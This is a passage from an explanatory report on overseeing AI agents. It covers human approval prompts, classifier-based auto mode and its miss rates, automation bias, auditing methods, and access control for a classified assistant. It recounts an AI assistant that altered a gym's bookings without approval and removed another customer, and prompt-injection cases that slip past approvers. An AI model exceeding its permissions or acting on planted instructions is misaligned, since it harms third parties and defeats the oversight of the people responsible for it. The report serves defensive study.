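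If the officer doesn't answer, the safe default for a secret document is to let the request expire. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners likewise want agents to stop and escalate when a situation is uncertain. An expired request could delay an urgent warning, so the office needs a deputy who receives unanswered requests after, say, fifteen minutes.

A second approver can help with the most serious actions. If two officers each miss a quarter of the bad messages and decide independently, only about 6 per cent get past both. But if the second officer relies on her colleague's signature, the figure stays near 25 per cent. A second approver also means more proper messages are blocked. If each officer wrongly refuses 14 per cent of them, and either can block a message, together they block about 26 per cent.

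The record should contain the exact call, what was on the screen, who decided, when, and why. The time the request was open is also useful to an auditor, because approving a forty-page attachment in four seconds suggests that the officer didn't read it.

### Which actions to hold

The Five Eyes guidance calls for human approval where an error would have serious consequences or an action is hard to reverse. Its examples are system resets, data leaving the network and the deletion of critical records. It also calls for holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. It suggests requiring several agents to agree before a moderate-stakes action proceeds, and requiring a person's approval as well when the stakes are high.

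In the same document, the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They probably still advise approval for high-stakes actions because a harmless task can lead to a harmful step. They say they want oversight to prevent agents from progressing into riskier activities by themselves. On this reading, approval is meant to catch unexpected steps, and adding an approver would not make the intelligence office's assistant acceptable. The simple scale is more permissive, because it allows an agent to handle secrets if the office adds enough safeguards.

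In August 2026, ABC News reported that an AI assistant in Australia, asked to book gym classes, had made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded the next day, noting that the user had not explicitly approved the removal and that the agent could not reverse it. The agency recommended that a person review and approve agents' actions, particularly those that may affect other people.

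Almost any scheme would put booking a class in its lowest tier, so a rule based on the task would not have triggered approval. A rule based on the action might have, if it required approval for any change to someone else's record. The prompt would then have needed to state the effect plainly, because the user would probably have approved one that said only "Update waiting list?"

Even with a clear prompt, the user had a reason to approve because she wanted the place, and the customer who lost out had no say. The gym was better placed to prevent this, because its software could have blocked one customer's assistant from altering another customer's booking.

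### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic wanted to replace most of these prompts with auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment comparing the two.

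A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they believed was a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own projects. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

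The testers blocked the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers blocked six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
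| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

In this test, the classifier and a hurried human reviewer together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone.

Testers blocked about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

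The early figure is arguably more important than the decline. Testers who had seen few prompts still approved about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can't be the main reason testers caught so few overall. Showing people fewer prompts might bring the share they catch back to 17 per cent, which is still very poor.

These numbers may not carry over directly to other settings. The testers had nothing to lose, and a developer whose own database is at stake may read more carefully. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual. The commands were clearly dangerous, which makes them easier for a classifier to catch, and the announcement gives no false-alarm rate for either side. Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it benefits when customers leave agents running for longer. Still, the gap was 75 percentage points,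 and none of these weaknesses seems likely to explain all of it.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most prompts concern safe commands, so a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, which is stronger evidence because it suggests that they read the plans, even if they may be rejecting them over matters of taste.

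Anthropic also looked at sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. A model graded each session for harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Harm as serious as deleting rows from a live database occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

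A quarter of interactive sessions already began in a mode that skips all permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, attributes 105 of them partly to failures of user review. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information to judge. In one such prompt, the agent asked to run a file called "setup.py", which looks routine but permits whatever code is inside. Gomes and McPeak of Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, similarly justify their company's automatic reviewer by saying that people stop reading carefully after enough prompts.

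### An automatic approver

In auto mode, as Anthropic described it in March 2026, actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without being checked by the classifier. So do edits inside the project's folder, which the user can undo later. The classifier checks everything else, including commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the computer.

Anthropic's classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the material the agent has read. Anthropic removes the explanations because they could lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the material because it could contain a prompt injection. The classifier therefore compares the agent's proposed action with the user's request. A human approver usually sees the agent's own explanation, which is the part most likely to mislead her.

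The check has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that errs towards blocking, and the second, which is slower, reasons about the actions the first has flagged. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the second stage cut the false-alarm rate from 8.5 to 0.4 per cent. But it also raised the miss rate, from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions, and from 1.8 to 5.7 per cent on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. The 17 per cent is based on about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 9 and 30 per cent.

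In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent prepares to overwrite the project's shared history. The classifier treats the request as permission, although the user never mentioned overwriting anything.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on requests deliberately made ambiguous in this way. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that went too far, partly because edits inside the project never reach the classifier. Anthropic has since given the classifier more information about its surroundings. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the miss rate on artificial attacks then fell from 12 to 7 per cent. The improvement may not carry over to ambiguous requests, which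 differ from these attacks.

The classifier thus handles obvious dangers well but does badly when the danger depends on what the user meant. The 1,053 testers saw only obvious dangers. Nobody has run the same comparison on ambiguous requests, where the user has one advantage because she knows what she wanted. That's a reason to ask her about her intentions ("Do you want to overwrite your colleagues' changes?") and to leave obviously destructive commands to software.

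Anthropic made auto mode the default for most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. In October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and in March it called auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review". The experiment doesn't contradict this, because it measured routine approvals, which people seldom review carefully.

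### Automation bias before agents

Researchers found similar failures long before language models. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. In 1999 Skitka and colleagues found that people doing simulated flight tasks followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves, and cross-checked less when they had automation. In 2019 Green and Chen gave people pretrial case files, some with an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which recounts both experiments, attributes the second result to anchoring, in which people start from the score and adjust too little.

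Expertise only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. In a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. Real products may make fewer errors, which would reduce the harm but also give readers more reason to trust them.

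The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. Approving an agent's action is also easier than refusing it, because approving takes one click, while refusing may mean finding out what the agent was doing and finishing the job by hand.

These studies mostly concern advice that people receive and then act on. An approver has less information, because the agent has already chosen the action and the approver may not have followed the work leading up to it. Mitchell and colleagues connect this with Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the more an automated system does, the more its operator loses the skills and awareness needed to take over. They argue that people who oversee agents lose skills and awareness in the same way, and they recommend training,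 rotating staff and deliberate pauses in the agent's work. Their work is a position paper, and much of the evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from uses of AI other than overseeing agents.

### What the approver sees

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied requests that look harmless on their own. In one example, a user asks an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A hidden instruction in a supplier's note makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file called "report.csv", and the agent then asks for approval to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so an approver who is shown only this step has no reason to refuse.

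The team gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Every volunteer used one of four screens:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The action's exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
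| The same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen showed that the attachment came from the raw invoices and that sending it would give the auditor those invoices. The volunteer still had to compare this with the instruction about totals.

Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. Arranging them around the consequence may have helped further, but with only 20 people per screen the difference could be due to chance. The arrangement made no difference for violations that depended on several linked steps, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either the log or the summary. The volunteers also had an easier job than a real approver in one respect, because half of their requests were bad, which gave them reason to stay alert. An approver who sees only one bad request a month may do much worse.

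A clearer display can also create false confidence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that operates a web browser. In the first, one participant read in the agent's log that it had put three items in a shopping basket and believed it, although the basket contained only two. For the last study, the team designed a screen that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The samples are small, but the basket error shows why an approver needs evidence that doesn't come from the agent.

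Yan's experiment found that fewer prompts alone brought no visible improvement. Its 113 participants, all from outside the software industry, supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6 per cent of the seven. A second group saw only ten actions picked out by a model, including all seven that overstepped, and blocked 53.9 per cent of the seven.

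A third group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They blocked only 97 of 245 such actions, or about 40 per cent. Four out of five of their rules only required the agent to ask for approval, which they usually gave. All three groups felt about equally in control, so an approver's sense of control is poor evidence that approval is working.

Some of the blocking rates look worse than they are, because some actions outside the task were welcome. Nearly everyone, for example, let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight. But the people who approved every action decided quickly, spending 142 seconds on all 18, or about eight seconds each.

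### How to spend an approver's attention

If the intelligence office's assistants produce 400 approval requests a day and an officer spends 20 seconds on each, she has to work for about two hours and 13 minutes without a break. If the software sends her only the eight riskiest requests, she can spend two minutes on each and finish in 16 minutes.

The other 392 requests still need a rule. The software could let most of them proceed with an entry in the log and block the plainly forbidden ones, such as a message to an unknown address. How much harm the officer then prevents depends on both the sorting and her judgement:

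harmful actions she stops = share that reach her × share of those she refuses

If the sorting sends her 90 per cent of the harmful actions and she refuses three-quarters of those, she stops about 68 per cent of them. If all 400 reach her and she does as well as Anthropic's testers, she stops about 14 per cent. If she still refuses three-quarters of the harmful actions she sees, the shorter list stops more of them than the full list as long as the sorting catches more than about 18 per cent. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers achieved roughly that three-quarters rate with the best screen, so it may be optimistic for an office where bad requests are rare.

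The officer is most useful in cases the software cannot decide. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that traces where each file came from. When they let it block actions without human approval, the number of attack runs in which one agent took an unauthorised action fell from 52 out of 120 to 6. The monitor could also report that it lacked the evidence to decide, and they suggest sending those cases to a person, along with a note of what evidence is missing. Such cases would be a better use of the officer's eight places than obvious dangers that the software could block by itself.

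The office can occasionally give the officer a request that the software rated harmless, which may reveal errors in the sorting. It can also plant a harmless test that looks dangerous, as Anthropic did, to see whether the officer refuses it.

No study has yet compared eight well-prepared requests a day with 400 quick ones in a real office, so the case for fewer, better-prepared requests is indirect. The evidence supports asking for human approval when the decision is rare, the stakes justify several minutes' work, and the reviewer has information that the agent didn't write. All three conditions matter, because Yan's participants approved too much even with few prompts, and Anthropic's testers did badly even before the prompts piled up. Users readily reject plans, which suggests that people engage with a request when it comes early and covers something worth discussing.

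It can also help for the approver to form a view before she sees the agent's answer. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) describes a workflow for AI-assisted social science in which researchers approve the method before they can see the results, so that a welcome result can't influence their approval. The study didn't observe how the researchers made their decisions, so it supports the design more than any claim about their psychology. In the intelligence office, for example, the officer could decide, before she reads the assistant's message, which ministries may receive reports on the port.

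There is little evidence that routinely asking busy users to approve technical commands is an effective safeguard. These prompts may still stop a few bad actions, and they are better than nothing for someone who has no classifier and hasn't restricted the system's access. But an organisation shouldn't count them as the human approval that a higher tier requires.

### Approval and blame

Approval also establishes who answers for an action. The Five Eyes agencies tell organisations to assign responsibility clearly for errors and bad outcomes. Otherwise, when several agents have contributed to a wrong payment, it can be hard to tell whose decision it was. A named approver gives investigators a starting point, and an approver who knows her name is on the record may read more carefully. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, though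 it doesn't say definitively how large the effect is.

A signature can shift blame to the person who approves a request even if the approval prevents nothing. Suppose an officer approves 400 requests in a day and one of them leaks a secret. Her name is beside it in the log, and her managers can say that a human authorised the release. She gets the blame, although they chose the number of requests, the screen and the time available. An organisation that benefits from this has little reason to remove useless approval prompts.

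*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets out a fairer condition, which assigns responsibility to a person who understood the system and could influence what it did. The officer meets this condition if she had the relevant facts, enough time to consider them, and the freedom to refuse without being punished for the delay. Otherwise, most of the responsibility belongs to whoever designed the approval step. Investigators can judge this only if the log also shows how many requests she received that day and what information each one included.

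## Regular audits

A safeguard can stop working without anyone noticing. If a software update switches off the intelligence office's filter, the assistant still drafts assessments and no alarm sounds. If the officer who approves the assistant's messages stops reading them, the messages go out sooner, and the analysts may think the system has improved.

An auditor who has no part in running the system looks for failures like these at set intervals and after major changes. She gathers her own evidence instead of relying on the operators' account.

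Monitoring, testing before release and certification overlap with auditing but serve different purposes. The duty officer checks whether the assistant is doing anything wrong today, and the auditor checks whether the duty officer would notice if it were. Testers who attack the assistant before release learn what that version might do, but the office may later run a different one. A certificate is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a published standard. Certifiers often base it on an audit, but an office can commission an audit without seeking a certificate, and it will usually learn more from the audit's list of faults than from a certificate.

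### An audit of the classified assistant

Suppose the auditor comes from another department, reports to someone outside the intelligence office, and is cleared to read the office's reports. The office gives her the list of safeguards that officials required when they approved the assistant for use. She compares that list with what she finds.

She starts by checking who has access. Personnel records list 40 analysts who may use the assistant, but the software has 43 active accounts. Two belong to analysts who changed jobs in the spring, and the third is a test account that the supplier forgot to delete. She also checks what the assistant can reach, including the collections it can search and the addresses its send tool accepts.

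Next she draws 300 tool calls at random from the year's log, because operators who choose the examples tend to choose tidy ones. For a search, she checks that the analyst was entitled to see the reports it returned. For a message, she checks that an authorised officer approved it and that the version sent matches the one on the officer's screen. A call that never reached the log can't turn up in her sample, so she also compares the number of logged messages with the mail server's count.

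The log covers only the cases that arose, so she plants some bad ones. She gives the filter 20 drafts that it should block. Over two weeks she also slips eight messages with a wrong recipient or attachment into the approvers' queue. One senior official knows about the test, and the software discards any planted message that an officer approves.

Finally, she lists what has changed since the last audit, such as model versions, tools, connectors and alert settings, and looks for the decision that permitted each change. Her report might include these findings:

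| Finding | Risk | Repair | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two former analysts can still search reports | High | Close the accounts and check what they opened | Same day |
| Officers approved three of the eight planted messages | High | Send officers fewer requests, with better information | 30 days |
| The supplier updated the model in May and nobody retested the filter | Moderate | Retest now and after every update | 14 days |
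| Six approvals have no record of what was on the screen | Low | Correct the logging software | 60 days |

The office still has to fix the problems the audit found. Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026), guidance from an industry body, tells companies to rank findings by risk, give each one an owner and a deadline, and check afterwards that the fix worked. Here, the auditor would plant another batch of messages after a month.

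### What 300 records can show

Suppose the auditor samples 300 tool calls and finds no faults. If 1 per cent of all calls were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be about 5 per cent (0.99³⁰⁰). She can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the fault rate is below about 1 per cent. When a sample has no faults, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

Finding no faults in a random sample of 300 records provides limited reassurance. The assistant makes 12,000 tool calls a day, so a fault rate of 1 per cent would mean 120 faulty calls a day. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 calls would still happen about once a day, but the sample would include an example only about 3 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰). The auditor would need about 30,000 records to have a 95 per cent chance of finding one.

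An auditor can be much more likely to find a fault if she samples the calls where it is most likely to occur. Suppose a fault affects only messages to new addresses, which make up 2 per cent of all calls, and occurs in one of every 200 such messages. A random sample of 300 of these messages has a 78 per cent chance of including the fault. But she would learn nothing from this sample about the other 98 per cent of calls.

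Planted tests have the same limits. If the filter blocks all 20 test drafts, its miss rate on similar drafts could still be as high as 14 per cent. Failures are more informative than successes. Three wrong approvals out of eight planted messages are enough to prove that officers miss some bad messages, though eight is too few to estimate how often.

### Audits that adapt as they go

An experienced auditor rarely keeps to a fixed sample. If she finds errors in two summaries of shipping reports, she reads more of them and stops when she is satisfied. Ordinary significance tests assume a sample size fixed in advance. If she recalculates after every case and stops as soon as the result looks significant, she can eventually conclude that a good system is faulty.

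*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that lets an auditor choose each case based on the previous ones and stop at any time. The method treats the audit as a series of bets against a claim about the system, for example that it is right at least 90 per cent of the time on every group of cases that makes up 5 per cent or more of its work.

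The auditor starts with an imaginary £1. Suppose she suspects that the system is right only 70 per cent of the time on shipping reports. She draws a shipping report at random and scores the summary. Her money is then multiplied by the probability of that result if she is right, divided by its probability if the system only just meets the standard:

wrong summary: 0.3 ÷ 0.1 = 3

correct summary: 0.7 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.78

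If the system is right 90 per cent of the time, these bets gain nothing on average, because 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × (0.7 ÷ 0.9) = 1. However she chooses cases or decides when to stop, she can't expect a profit, and the chance that her money ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. If it does, she can reject the claim with no more than a 5 per cent risk of accusing a good system. Four wrong summaries and five correct ones would be enough, since 3⁴ × 0.78⁵ is about 23.

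Showing that a system passes is harder, because a good result may only mean that the auditor looked in the wrong places. Zhou and colleagues have her set a number of cases, such as 100, to search for a weak group. They prove that no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before she has checked them all. After that, she also bets that the groups she is choosing meet the standard, and if those bets reach £20, the system passes her audit. But the pass rules out weak groups in general only if her way of searching would eventually have found one. The method also assumes that she draws cases at random within each group and that the scores don't influence one another.

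The team tested the method on simulated systems that answered science questions, some of them made worse at chemistry. Adaptive searches found the weakness much more often than audits with a fixed plan, which frequently passed the faulty systems. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could confirm it with about 15 to 25 cases.

A second test used a real tool that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. The tool agreed with human readers 88 per cent of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across 28 categories. The automated auditor didn't have the category labels, yet it came to sample mostly from the categories where the tool was less accurate.

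The intelligence office could use this method to check the quality of summaries. It would help much less with leaks, because a fault that occurs once in 10,000 calls is far rarer than the 5 per cent groups in these experiments. The experiments used only automated auditors, so nobody yet knows how well the method works for human auditors.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

Some of the best-documented AI audits are those required by New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, employers may not use an automated hiring tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

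These audits mainly test a tool's results rather than its safeguards. An independent auditor calculates how often the tool selects people from each sex and racial group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), researchers searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, 267 of these employers had open jobs in the city, and the researchers found only 14 audit reports and 12 notices among them. Employers have wide discretion over whether their tools fall under the law, so an outsider can't tell whether the rest broke it, used exempt tools or used no tools at all.

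In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues analysed all 116 audits they could find by November 2024. In 83 per cent of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Most of the published ratios were above 0.8, but 70 per cent could have been below it under the extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure would be 28 per cent.

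Some auditors used invented data, which the law allows when there are too few real records. At least one audit used scores from a random-number generator, so it couldn't measure how the tool treats real applicants. The team found 2024 follow-ups to only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, so some audits also seem to have lapsed.

In December 2025 the state comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints. The city has since promised to adopt most of the recommendations, according to *NY State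 Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* by DCI Consulting, which conducts many of the bias audits.

The comptroller's staff found these problems by examining companies directly. If they had only checked that the city was carrying out reviews, they might well have passed it.

### Outside audits of AI companies

The shop and the intelligence office can't inspect how a model company trains or protects its models. An outside auditor could do this and also check whether the company follows its own safety framework.

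Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of this kind for the companies with the most capable models. Each audit would have one of four levels, which describe how much confidence its conclusions deserve:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and some internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed systems, deliberate concealment |
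| 2: moderate | Months; internal records, staff interviews and deeper access to models | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3: high | Several years; full access and authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception, weaknesses unknown to the whole industry |
| 4: very high | Continuous; several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Very little, if the methods work as intended |

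At level 1, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought levels 3 and 4 might become feasible during 2027 if serious investment began soon. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models and could gain business from the proposal, though a company that assesses itself has a more direct conflict of interest.

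Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028. The law covers developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). An independent auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, explain any deviations and assess its internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy. Skipping the audit can cost up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

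Other states are focusing on the auditors. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, California will set up a register of AI auditors and bar unregistered firms from doing audits, while Virginia is studying a licensing scheme. The coalition, an advocacy group, advised lawmakers on some of these measures.

Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports a voluntary federal agreement under which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement sets no date for the auditors to finish, so a company could meet the deadline just by signing a contract.

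### Which systems need audits, and how often

The simple scale reserves regular audits for the top tier, partly because of cost. The shop has little reason to pay for weeks of an expert's time to prevent a few wrong answers about coats. The intelligence office has more to lose and more safeguards that can fail unnoticed. Several of those safeguards depend on people, whose attention can fade.

Secrecy is another reason for regular audits. Hardly anyone outside the intelligence office can see its assistant fail, so the auditor may be the only outsider who ever examines it. The shop's chatbot gets more outside scrutiny, because customers complain when it gets the returns policy wrong and any researcher can test it from home.

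Some guidance recommends audits much more widely. The Cloud Security Alliance wants all AI providers to have an independent assessment at least once a year, and more often when the risk is higher. It gives priority to high-risk systems that handle sensitive data, make decisions on their own or deal with the public. The shop could probably meet the yearly minimum with the short check of its filter and logs.

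How often to audit depends mainly on how long the organisation can tolerate a broken safeguard. If a safeguard fails at a random time and only an audit would reveal it, it stays broken for an average of half the interval between audits. With yearly audits, that is six months. At 400 requests per working day, the officers could approve about 50,000 in that time. Quarterly audits would reduce the average to about six weeks, but they could cost nearly four times as much.

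The office can check different things on different schedules. Software could compare accounts with personnel records every night, and an auditor could plant a few test messages each month. The office could then run a full audit once a year, a common interval for control reviews in defence, and an extra one after a serious incident or a change of model. Brundage and colleagues recommend a similar mix for AI companies.

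### Paperwork, pay and change

An audit that only checks paperwork can be worse than none, because people may then trust a safeguard that doesn't work. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that badly designed outside assessment could protect AI companies more than people. In New York, for example, one auditor in Gerchick and colleagues' collection declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Planted tests and repeated checks are much harder to satisfy with documents alone, though they take more of the auditor's time.

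Auditors may also be reluctant to criticise whoever pays them. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors earning most of their revenue from a few large clients. In New York, nearly all the employers with reports for both years kept the same auditor. They may have been happy with the work or preferred an auditor who caused no trouble.

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks AI companies to use evaluators they don't own or govern and have no other significant business with. It also rules out payment that depends on the findings. But an auditor on a fixed fee still wants the company to hire her next year. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and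 fund evaluators. This would be a stronger remedy if that body, rather than the company, also chose the auditor.

Systems also change between audits. Brundage and colleagues note that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire automatically when any of those conditions changes. At the intelligence office, the filter's result on the 20 test drafts would apply only to the current model and filter, and an update to either would require a new test. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. Repeating an old test more often doesn't help if it no longer measures the right thing.

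### When every log entry looks proper

An agent with legitimate access can do harm without leaving an irregular entry in the log. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, an agent sends raw invoices in an ordinary-looking file. The agent was allowed to read the invoices, the recipient was correct, and an officer could have approved the message in good faith. An auditor who checked only permissions and signatures would find nothing wrong.

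A larger sample wouldn't solve this, because the sampling arithmetic only holds if the auditor recognises a fault when she draws one. She has to start from the analyst's original request and check whether each step was needed to fulfil it. She can trace the contents of an attachment back to their sources, search the pages the assistant read for hidden instructions, and ask the analyst what he wanted before showing him what the assistant sent.

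If checking a message takes an hour, an auditor might manage ten in an audit. Even if all ten have no faults, up to about 26 per cent of similar messages could still be faulty. The auditor should spend those hours on the messages that would do the most damage in the wrong hands, and use a random sample to look for simpler faults.

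## Systems that handle classified information

An auditor who discovers a leak at the intelligence office can close the route, but she can't undo the disclosure. The shop can reset a stolen password in a minute, but an informant's identity stays exposed once a hostile government knows it. The office therefore depends mainly on measures that prevent disclosure. The two most important, both older than AI, are isolation, which keeps the assistant's network separate from other networks, and access control, which limits the reports each person can read.

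### Clearance and need to know

The US government classifies information at three levels, based on how much its disclosure could harm national security. Disclosure could cause damage if the information is Confidential, serious damage if it is Secret, and exceptionally grave damage if it is Top Secret. A clearance is an official decision to trust a person with information up to one of these levels.

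To read classified information, a person must have the right level of clearance and also need that particular information for her work, a condition known as "need to know". An analyst who studies ports may hold a Top Secret clearance and still have no right to open a file on a colleague's informant in a foreign ministry. The most sensitive collections, often called compartments, each have their own list of approved readers.

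Analysts have different permissions, so an answer that is proper for one can be a breach for another. A filter can't distinguish these cases from the wording alone. An analyst's permissions can also change the day she moves to another team.

Controlled unclassified information (CUI) ranks below the classified levels, but US agencies must still protect it by law or policy. Examples include contract prices and some personal records. Reading CUI doesn't require a clearance, but agencies can't post it on public websites.

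### A summary of the wrong report

Suppose an analyst with a Secret clearance asks the assistant about the new cranes at the foreign port. The software has already split every report into short passages and converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It converts her question the same way, finds the twelve passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, and gives them to the model, which writes a summary.

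The account used to prepare the passages needed access to every collection. If the software also uses that account to search, it searches every collection. One of the twelve passages comes from a Top Secret report based on an informant. The software writes in its summary that the cranes can lift missile containers, "according to an engineer on the project". Although nobody attacked the system and the summary is accurate, the analyst now knows that the office has an informant and roughly where he works.

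The office could instruct the model to leave out anything the analyst isn't allowed to see. But the model might fail to follow the instruction or misjudge a passage, and even a refusal can reveal information. If the assistant replies that it can't discuss one of its sources on the cranes, she learns that the source exists.

The software should apply an analyst's permissions before the model receives anything. It can run the search with her access rights, so that it never retrieves passages she may not read. Each passage needs to keep its report's classification and list of permitted readers, and the software should withhold unlabeled passages from everyone. It also has to check the analyst's current rights for every question. Otherwise, an analyst who has changed teams could still get her old team's secrets.

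If the assistant sends its summary to other people, their rights matter as well:

reports it may use = reports that the analyst and every recipient may all read

Adding one junior colleague to the recipients could remove half the sources. The analyst may find this annoying, but she can send two versions.

This check doesn't cover every copy. To save time, the software may store its answers to common questions, and an analyst could then receive an answer written for someone with a higher clearance. The assistant's notes from earlier sessions carry the same risk. Training a model on the reports is riskier, because it spreads their contents across millions or billions of numbers, with no record of who may read them. The office would have to assume that anyone who can question the model might extract any of the contents. It's safer to keep secrets in a searchable store, where the software can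 check each request and the office can delete a report.

Isolation helps against the hidden instruction in the port report, because a network with no outside connection can't carry a message to a stranger. It would not have helped against the analyst, who was already inside the network, so the office needs both measures.

### What the other safeguards can add

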